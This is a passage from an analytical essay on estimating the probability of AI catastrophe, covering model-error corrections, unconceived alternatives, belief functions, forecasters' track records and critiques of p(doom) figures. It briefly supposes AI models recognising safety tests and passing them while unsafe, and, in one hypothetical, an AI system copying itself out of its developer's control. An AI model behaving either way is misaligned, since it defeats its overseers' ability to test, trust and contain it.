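The correction always pulls the estimate towards the fallback, so it raises answers below the fallback and lowers those above it. When the model's answer is low, the fallback can contribute more to the result than the model does. It accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the 1.8% result. If the forecaster spent months improving the model and halved its answer to 0.2%, the corrected risk would fall only to 1.6%.

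Ord and colleagues count a model as sound if it is accurate enough for the question, even if some details are wrong. Newton's mechanics, for example, is sound for many purposes but not for describing the electrons in an atom. A model of AI risk that leaves out governments is therefore unsound only if including them would change the answer substantially. The correction for model error applies only to a model's output. An all-things-considered forecast should already allow for that error, so correcting it again would count the same doubt twice.

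### How often expert calculations fail

Ord and colleagues were mainly interested in very small risks. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The reader's overall estimate is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophes. When the stated probability is that small, practically all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

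Serious mistakes are far more common than that. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal's papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Careful work on dangerous things fails too. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics and knew the stakes, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which produced most of the energy.

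A flawed argument can still reach a roughly correct conclusion. A particle collider at Brookhaven in New York had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in its safety case. The case relied on the Earth having survived natural particle collisions, but if it hadn't, nobody would be here to notice. After allowing for this, the researchers still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

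One objection to the correction is that extra uncertainty could as easily lower an estimate as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that almost any fallback estimate is higher than one in a billion. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. With 70% trust in his model and a fallback estimate of 5%, Soares's 77% would fall to 55%. A critic who lowers his forecast because the model may be wrong should also raise another model's estimate of 0.01% for the same reason.

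A second argument can make the estimate depend less on the fallback. If two independent arguments each have a 30% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 9%. If both give a risk of 0.4% and the fallback is still 5%, the corrected risk is 0.8%, compared with 1.8% for one argument. But two AI forecasts that ignore the same process are not independent, because one omission can undermine both.

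### Where the fallback could come from

Ord and colleagues consider the fallback the hardest part of the formula to estimate. Forecasters could take it from several sources, all open to reasonable dispute.

Humans have never gone extinct, so Rowe and Beard note that nobody can calculate from the historical record how often it happens. A forecaster has to base the fallback estimate on something comparable instead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project with worried experts and sceptics, the worried group pointed to intelligent species that had driven less intelligent ones extinct, which suggests a high fallback. The sceptics thought sweeping changes usually happen slowly, which suggests a low one.

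Other people's forecasts are easier to find, but they vary too much to settle the question. The superforecasters' 2022 median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 would leave a model's 0.4% almost unchanged. The AI safety leaders' 25%, for a broader event, would raise it to 7.8%. The forecasters may also have relied on the same assumptions as the model, in which case their forecasts are a poor guide to the risk if those assumptions are wrong.

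If a forecaster who knows nothing splits the probability evenly among the possible outcomes, the probability of catastrophe depends on how the forecaster divides those outcomes. It is 50% if they are catastrophe and no catastrophe, but two-thirds if they are extinction, permanent loss of control and neither.

Forecasters could also fall back on what they believed before building the model, in case the model is wrong. This at least draws on everything they know, but those beliefs probably shaped the model too. Someone who has always thought AI harmless may choose both a reassuring model and a reassuring fallback.

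### The catch-all problem

Forecasters normally learn from evidence by asking how likely it was under each hypothesis, as in the earlier comparison of slow and fast rates of discovery. They would like to use evidence to check whether their models are missing something, but they run into the catch-all problem, which is that nobody can work out how likely the evidence was under an explanation nobody has thought of. An unknown process might have made the three discoveries in that example almost certain or almost impossible.

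In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that nobody can work out how well unstated theories fit the evidence, because that would require predicting the future history of science. Popper had argued that such prediction is impossible. Salmon suggested comparing only the theories that people have stated. In the discovery example, this makes the fast rate about seven times as likely as the slow one, whatever probability we give the unstated theories.

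That is enough to choose between two theories but not to make a forecast. The fast rate has an 87% probability only if no other theory could be true. If the catch-all has a 30% probability after the discoveries, the fast rate has only a 61% probability.

Statisticians were arguing about how to allow for a model being wrong by the early 1960s. *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reproduces a discussion in which George Barnard objected to Leonard Savage's approach because probabilities add up to 100% only if the list of possibilities is complete. Since it never is, the share left for unlisted hypotheses could be anything up to 100%. Savage replied that adding "something else" to the list works well enough if you can honestly say that it is improbable.

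Few people could honestly say that about a forecast of AI in 2100. It may be hard to say even in basic science. The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks scientists have very likely missed theories at least as plausible as their best ones. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* examines his argument.

One response is to give the catch-all a set of probabilities instead of a single figure, as *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) does. If a forecaster gave it between 10% and 40% after the three discoveries, the probability of the fast rate would be between 52% and 78%. This range reflects the forecaster's uncertainty better than 87% does, but the forecaster still has to choose the 10% and the 40%.

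### When a new possibility comes to light

People eventually think of some of the missing possibilities. Columbus could have listed sinking, turning back and reaching India as possible results of his voyage, but he could not have listed finding a continent unknown to Europeans. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø use this example in a theory of how people should revise their probabilities after such a surprise. Under their rule, set out in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), the probabilities of the old possibilities all shrink by the same fraction to make room for the new one, so the ratios between them stay the same.

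Suppose a forecaster assigns 6% to an AI takeover, 4% to a catastrophe caused by human misuse, and 90% to developers keeping AI safe. The forecaster then reads about gradual disempowerment and assigns it 10%. The rule shrinks each of the old possibilities by a tenth, to 5.4%, 3.6% and 81%. Takeover is still one and a half times as likely as misuse, but the total risk has risen from 10% to 19%. If the new possibility had been a safe one, such as a worldwide ban on dangerous AI, the total risk would have fallen to 9%. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

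In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that the rule often fails. In their example, you see your partner, who was supposedly working late, go into your best friend's house, and you suspect an affair. Then someone suggests that the two of them may be planning your surprise party. That should make an affair less likely compared with an innocent friendship, so the old possibilities should not keep their relative probabilities.

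The same can happen with AI. A forecaster may see a model pass every safety test and conclude that it is probably safe. Learning that models can recognise tests gives the forecaster another explanation for the good results, and should lower the odds that the model is safe rather than dangerous.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule covers every surprise. The proportional rule works when the new possibility doesn't change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. For example, learning that your landlord may sell your flat shouldn't change how likely you think noisy neighbours are compared with quiet ones. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the rule to discoveries that eliminate old possibilities, but that doesn't help with the surprise party, because discovering that possibility doesn't eliminate any others.

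Steele and Stefánsson defend a rule for people who expect to be surprised. Their probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after the surprise, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a forecaster now estimates a 10% risk, but thinks future discoveries are equally likely to raise the estimate to 30% or cut it to 4%. The average is 17%, so the forecaster should raise the estimate to that now. Likewise, critics who are confident that missing factors will prove mostly reassuring should lower their estimates now and explain why they expect reassurance.

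People can also learn when to expect surprises. Steele and Stefánsson suggest looking at how often a person has overlooked something important in similarly new or complicated situations. This is a reason for a large catch-all in AI forecasts, but it doesn't show exactly how large, or how much of the catch-all would be catastrophic.

Ordinary Bayesian methods guarantee that forecasts will eventually match the true hypothesis as evidence accumulates, provided that hypothesis is on the list from the start. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee when people add hypotheses along the way, and offers a version that partly restores it. But a long-run guarantee is of little use in forecasting a catastrophe that can happen only once.

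### Escaping from model-land

Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith, who study how people use models to make decisions, care more about getting modellers to admit that a model may mislead than about finding a perfect rule. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) defines "model-land" as an imaginary place where a model's assumptions are all true. Many economic models before the 2008 financial crisis had no financial sector, so a banking collapse could not happen in them.

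Thompson and Smith warn that in some complex systems a small error in a model's structure can grow until the forecast is badly wrong. They call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a tiny difference in starting conditions has large consequences. Adding detail can make a model less accurate.

Thompson and Smith distinguish weather-like tasks from climate-like ones. A weather forecaster makes a new forecast every few hours and soon finds out how good it was, whereas a climate forecaster may have to wait until 2100, long after everyone has stopped using the model. For climate-like tasks, they recommend that experts judge how far to trust the model and publish the chance of a "Big Surprise", meaning an important event that the model cannot produce.

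The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) did something like this in 2013. For global temperature in 2100, 90% of its models' results fell within a certain range, but its experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of doing so. This raised the chance of a result outside the range from 10% to about a third. Thompson and Smith point out that anyone who presents a model's results as real-world probabilities without such an adjustment is in effect treating the model as perfect.

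Forecasting existential risk from AI is like forecasting climate, but with less evidence. Climate scientists can at least check how well their models reproduce past temperatures. An AI forecaster can still state how likely the model is to mislead, for example by publishing "0.4%, with a 30% chance that this model is badly misleading". Readers could then combine that with their own estimate of the risk if the model is wrong, instead of mistaking 0.4% for the whole risk. An estimate of 5% would give a total of about 1.8%, and an estimate of 20% would give about 6.3%.

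### Reporting belief, plausibility and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (May 2026), Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, proposed reporting the uncertainty without reducing it to one probability. The paper starts with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three.

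Lohn uses "belief" for the strength of the evidence that something will happen. You know of one star on six faces, so your belief in rolling a star is 1/6. "Plausibility" is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Two faces are definitely blank, so up to four could have stars, and the plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two, 3/6, is ignorance. If you assume that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, of which one in three has a star, the probability is 1/3:

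Probability = belief ÷ (belief + evidence against)

Ignorance doesn't appear in this formula, so two experts can give the same probability for very different reasons.

| | Belief | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert who claims no ignorance | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who claims great ignorance | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% |

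The first expert has weighed all the evidence and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely, while the second has almost no evidence either way. A little new evidence could greatly change the second expert's answer. If it raised belief from 0.1% to 0.3%, the probability would double to 50%.

Lohn also shows that two groups could have the same 0.05% belief in a catastrophe, while one gives it a probability of 0.1% and the other 25%. They would disagree only about how strong the evidence against a catastrophe is, and therefore about how much remains unknown. To identify such differences, he wants officials to also ask experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

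The questions are simple, but the answers are hard to combine. Lohn imagines two independent experts who assign 15% and 20% to a catastrophe and the rest to no catastrophe. Their agreement on a catastrophe has a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%, and their agreement on no catastrophe has a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%. The remaining 29% is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 3 ÷ 71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. If the experts instead assign the rest to ignorance, both rules give a belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%.

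Lohn admits that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that experts have had more practice at estimating probabilities than at estimating what share of the relevant information they lack. That share may also be hard to estimate because they don't know what they are missing.

### When a decision needs one number

A more basic objection is that decisions may still require a single probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. On a simple cost-benefit comparison, it is worth buying if the disaster is more than 1% likely. An official who hears that the belief is 0.1% and the plausibility 99.7% still doesn't know whether to buy it. Doing nothing is also a decision, and it makes sense on this comparison only if the official treats the risk as below 1%.

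Rowe and Beard observe that policymakers often reduce a range to one number, such as the middle or one of the ends. In this example, the middle is about 50%, which nobody believes. Policymakers may also take a wide range as a sign that experts know too little to be worth listening to. Rowe and Beard think a high upper end is a reason to pay more attention to a risk.

The formula for model error connects the two approaches. If a model gives 0.4% and deserves 70% trust, the belief is 0.7 × 0.4% = 0.28%. The other 30% is ignorance, so the plausibility is 30.28%. The fallback determines where the single number falls between those limits. A fallback of zero gives 0.28%, one of 5% gives 1.8% and one of 100% gives 30.28%. Lohn's formula for probability would return the model's original 0.4%, because it assumes that the unknown part resembles the known part, which is a strong assumption when the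 worry is that the model left something out.

An official may not need to know exactly how likely disaster is if a safety argument is flawed, only how low that chance must be for the risk to be acceptable. Ord and colleagues calculated this for the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. If society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths and the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They used these numbers only as an illustration, but doubted that anyone could justify so low a figure without a further argument.

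The same method works for the $10 billion safeguard. With a model estimate of 0.4% and 70% trust in the model, the corrected risk exceeds 1% if the fallback is above 2.4%. The official can then ask experts whether the risk would be above or below 2.4% if the model were wrong, which is easier for them to answer than giving an exact probability.

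## What track records can and cannot show

An official who asks experts what the risk would be if a model were wrong still has to decide which experts to believe, usually by looking at how often they have been right before. Nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes, so the official has to judge experts by their forecasts on other questions. How much that record helps depends on how similar those questions are to questions about AI catastrophes.

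Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have the same problem. AI researchers have little practice at forecasting, superforecasters lack knowledge of AI, and Sarma and colleagues find no evidence on how much weight to give each group. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which the experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had failed.

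### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at old forecasts to see how far the foundation Open Philanthropy could rely on forecasts ten or more years ahead. He could learn very little from the old forecasts.

Many past forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Also in 1964, forecasters expected a central store of data with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet made that true, but the decade depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. Forecasters in 1980 predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million residents in 2000, but people disagree about where a city ends, and the available sources had no figures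 for exactly that year.

Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were. Getting half your predictions right is good if you gave each a 50% chance, but bad if you gave each 90%. Without comparing the forecasts to those made by a simple rule, nobody can tell whether the forecasters were skilled or only made easy predictions.

Recent forecasts of AI risk avoid some of these faults. The 2022 tournament defined extinction precisely and asked for probabilities. But superforecasters earned their reputation on much shorter-range questions, most of which looked one to six months ahead, according to Muehlhauser. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the research programme behind superforecasting was meant to help intelligence analysts, so it needed questions with quick answers, and that measuring extreme risks "never was the goal". The superforecasters may still be right about 2100,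 but their record is only weak evidence that they are.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

The best evidence on longer forecasts comes from a small, low-priority side project. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) graded forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible changes to national borders. Four people in the 1988 group and 11 in the 1997 group specialised in nuclear weapons, and nine in the 1997 group specialised in border conflicts. They all spent about a minute on each country.

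The study used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

| Average Brier score | Rule: nothing changes | Rule: predict the average rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
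|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists' forecasts were clearly more accurate than everyone else's. They also beat a rule that had the unfair advantage of using the rate at which countries actually acquired nuclear weapons. The specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that acquired them, average chances of 71% to 75%, while the non-specialists gave them 51% to 54%. Being a specialist made no difference to the accuracy of forecasts about borders.

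A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), measured how well forecasters ranked likely cases above unlikely ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The nuclear specialists' scores fell only from 0.98 for five-year forecasts to 0.97 for 25-year ones, while scores for forecasts about borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The follow-up suggests that the drops differ because the causes of nuclear proliferation are more regular. To build a bomb, a country needs certain technology and leaders who think it is worth the sanctions, whereas borders change for many different local reasons.

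Forecasting AI catastrophe looks more like forecasting borders in this respect. Carlsmith and Soares used nearly the same steps, yet their estimates differed by a factor of 15. The nuclear specialists could also study decades of countries that had tried to build a bomb or given up, while AI forecasters have no similar record to study.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their study had few forecasters, covered a fairly calm period and used slow-moving questions chosen to give people a fair chance. It shows that some 25-year forecasts can be good, which some sceptics had thought impossible. It does not support the idea that long-range forecasters generally exaggerate change, because the 25-year estimates were on average six percentage points too high for nuclear weapons but three points too low for borders.

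### Grading forecasts of nuclear war

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which is a closer comparison with AI catastrophe because it would be rare and very destructive. The nuclear specialists gave an average of 11% for the next 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better.

A peaceful quarter-century favours the specialists by a factor of only 1.09, because they gave it an 89% chance and the others gave it 82%. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of 25 peaceful years was 28%. The two groups gave almost the same answer for the next 100 years (40% and 42%), so knowing which group had scored better wouldn't help anyone choose a long-range estimate.

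Forecasts of human extinction from AI will be even harder to grade this way. The tournament's AI experts gave a median probability of 0.02% for extinction by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 0.0001%. If humanity survives to 2030, that will favour the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.0002.

### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

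| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

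Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. If these were four separate surprises, they would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1 (the product of one column divided by the product of the other). But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 2.5 to 1.

But the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology, though both groups expected too much. In 2024, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. A general habit of expecting little change would explain both results, since it makes forecasts more accurate when progress is slow and less accurate when it is fast.

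Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events. The no-change rule would also predict no extinction, and its record on that question would always look perfect because no one would survive to record a failure.

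Forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions did not show whose estimates of existential risk to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate. There were only 38 questions, several of them closely related, so the analysis could have missed a weak correlation.

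Forecasters had underestimated AI before. Grey and Segerie describe a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters predicted too little progress on MATH and MMLU. The forecasters made the same mistake in a follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts did even worse. So the experts' lead over superforecasters in the 2022 tournament may not last.

### How worried forecasters did on 2025

The research group Epoch AI checked the forecasts that 421 survey respondents made of where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most of them came to the survey through a newsletter or posts on X, and three-quarters thought that AI able to outdo humans at every task had more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction.

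The forecasters were good at predicting test scores. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They slightly overestimated the score on a coding test and underestimated the score on a hacking test, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

They did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear danger from its models to "high", and OpenAI did raise it. They also thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

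That last mistake matters for forecasts that include public reactions. If worried forecasters expect the public to become alarmed sooner than it does, they may also expect governments to act sooner, and their estimates of the risk would be too low. One survey question about one year is weak evidence for this, but it is one of the few cases where anyone has scored forecasts of people's reactions.

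### From capabilities to catastrophe

A forecast of catastrophe from AI depends both on when powerful AI arrives and on what happens then, so people who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its danger. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 gave a 20% chance that such AI would arrive by 2050 and a 5% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, for a total of 1%. After seeing the test scores, the forecaster might raise the 20% to 60%, which would bring the total to 3%, but the scores don't show whether the 5% was accurate.

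In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters saw much less danger than the experts did, even when both groups assumed that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. So even if the superforecasters turned out to be completely wrong about timing, they could still disagree with the experts about the danger.

Fast progress could also change the 5% in either direction. It leaves less time for safety research and new laws, which is a reason to raise the estimate. But systems capable of winning Olympiad gold have existed since July 2025 without causing a catastrophe, so someone who believed in 2022 that such a system would already threaten humanity should lower the estimate.

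### The case against using the probabilities in policy

These difficulties are central to Narayanan and Kapoor's case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In a liberal democracy, they say, the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts AI because of a forecast must therefore be able to justify that forecast to the public.

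Forecasters can justify a forecast by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do with drivers. Even for a Greek exit from the euro, which would have had no precedent, they could look at failed negotiations or at countries leaving other agreements. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

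Another way to get a probability is to calculate it from a theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes gives himself exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a thief, because he has worked out that the thief is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. AI forecasters have no theory that reliable. Some have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is shaky, and it has nothing to do with whether people will stay in control of AI.

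A forecaster with no past cases or theory to draw on can ask for trust only on the basis of past accuracy. But accuracy on one subject may not carry over to another. Few people would believe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year. The study of nuclear weapons and borders supports this caution, because expert knowledge helped with one and not the other, even though the two are closely related parts of world politics.

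### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody could detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. Both know the true chances exactly, and these are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true chance. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

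Under logarithmic scoring, the penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.5%, and F forecasts 0.5% while G forecasts 1%. If the event doesn't happen, F's penalty is 0.005 and G's is 0.010. That small difference appears on only one question in a hundred, while every coin-flip question adds 0.69 to each forecaster's penalty.

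G's minimum, ε, is 0.01 here. Only a share ε of the events have true chances below ε, and on those G scores worse than F by roughly ε on average, so the gap across all questions is around ε². Luck makes the average of N scores vary by about √(0.1/N), and F's lead becomes visible only when this variation is smaller than ε², which takes around 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or 100 million. Under the Brier score the gap is only about ε³, so it takes around 1/ε⁶ forecasts, or a trillion.

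These huge numbers depend on the setup. If F and G answered the same questions, luck would mostly cancel out, and about 150,000 questions would give F a 95% chance of scoring better. Asking only about rare events would reduce the number far more. Suppose G gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance was one in a million. If G were right, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them happened. When none did, people would have good reason to think G's figure was too high.

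Track records can therefore reveal exaggerated estimates of small risks where there are hundreds of comparable rare events, as there may be for industrial accidents. There is no such set of events for AI extinction, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's first complaint. The thought experiment shows that a good general record won't make up for this but doesn't add a separate reason to distrust the forecasts.

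### Reasons to expect inflated estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, mainly because of who makes them. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. In the AI safety community, a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, and people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting.

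Selection like this can have a large effect on the average forecast. Suppose 10% of AI researchers put the risk at 20% and the rest put it at 1%. The average is 2.9%. If the more worried researchers are three times as likely to answer a survey, the average answer is 5.8%. The median stays at 1%, though, and surveys and tournaments usually report medians.

Most of these groups probably have some selection, and it is obvious in the survey that Epoch AI checked. Selection can also lower estimates, since people who think AI is extremely dangerous may refuse to work on it, and employees of AI companies have a financial stake in its being safe. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive, but they leave them out of their essay because they think people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. A forecaster can't use that rule to work out whether estimates are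 too high or too low.

Logarithmic scoring doesn't reward exaggeration, although Narayanan and Kapoor also blame it for high forecasts. They argue that an unsure forecaster might play safe by choosing a high number, because the rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the rule for catastrophes because it penalizes underestimates so heavily, and society also has more to lose from underestimating them. But a forecaster who thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the true risk still gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that a median might be closer to what people mean by a belief, though the average is the right figure for making a decision.

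*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* summarises psychological research showing that people in general tend to overestimate the chances of rare events and underestimate those of very likely ones. This is a reason to lower an estimate of 1% if AI catastrophe really is rare, but the forecasters disagree about whether it is.

### What the replies answer

Defenders of the forecasts reply that officials who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one, as with the $10 billion safeguard. The same applies to Narayanan and Kapoor when they advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development. They came close to giving a figure when Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%. They wrote that this was about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic, which implies roughly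 0.015%.

This reply is an objection to the step from "these numbers are unreliable" to "policy should do without them". It doesn't address the complaints about evidence, since it supplies no past cases, theory or record of skill. If a decision depends on how large the risk is, leaving out the number only makes the assumption about its size harder to criticise. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that a made-up number can look more scientific than it is. Officials could address that concern by publishing the number with the reasons for it.

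A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, let alone that they would make things worse, as the essay also claims. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies would also do enough if the risk were high. This is a strong reply to their policy advice and to the idea that unreliable forecasts should be revised downward, but it doesn't make the forecasts more reliable.

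Another reader's comment supports the critics. An astronomer can estimate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect them, then estimate how much deflection would reduce that risk. There is no such starting point for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Two forecasters who both say they assume "no extra safety work" may therefore have quite different scenarios in mind.

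The most practical reply is to score forecasts of events that would come before a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for meaningful milestones in AI progress. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science.

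An intermediate question is also useful only if the two sides disagree about how likely the event is. In the institute's project, the worried experts put the risk at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Somebody who finds them equally believable would start at about 10%. Suppose the worried group gives a 60% chance that an AI system will copy itself out of its developer's control by a certain date, and the sceptics give 20%. If it happens, the worried group becomes three times as believable as the sceptics, and the estimate rises to 15%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to just under 7%. A few such questions could move a forecast a long way, but if both groups had said 40%, the estimate would have stayed the same whether or not it happened.

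This partly answers the complaint that nobody can measure skill, because it tests some of the beliefs behind the estimates. It can't test the final step, from a system that escapes to one that permanently defeats everyone. For that step, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed in *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) scoring top forecasters on how well they predict one another's answers, the method the tournament used. Narayanan and Kapoor object that participants in future tournaments could start from the published medians. Agreement would then grow without anyone learning more about AI.

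The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, it will be strong evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better, but the two groups could still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

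## How forecasters can handle what their models leave out

Forecasters must decide before 2030 how to handle the gaps in their models. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is the best-documented example because it has published its forecasts, its adjustments and many of its mistakes since April 2025. The group forecasts when AI systems will reach certain abilities, not whether they will cause a catastrophe. Like forecasters of existential risk, its members have to decide how far to correct a model they know is incomplete, but they find out much sooner whether they were right.

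### Adjusting for unknown errors

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. These are AI systems that can do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. According to a note added later, 2027 was the writers' most likely year for human-level AI, not their median. A year can be the most likely one even if it has only a 20% probability and there is a 60% chance that the event happens later.

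Eli Lifland's model gave a median date of December 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. He suspected that the model had mistakes and limitations nobody had found yet, so he moved his own median to 2030.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, went through the model's code in 2025 and thought it was pretty bad. The group had also published an "all things considered" forecast that allowed for politics and the economy, but it didn't explain how, so titotal left it out of the critique.

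The critique's most striking point was about a curve. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, judged by how long they take people. In one version of the model, the time horizon started at 15 minutes and doubled after 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Even an endless series of such doublings takes only a limited time:

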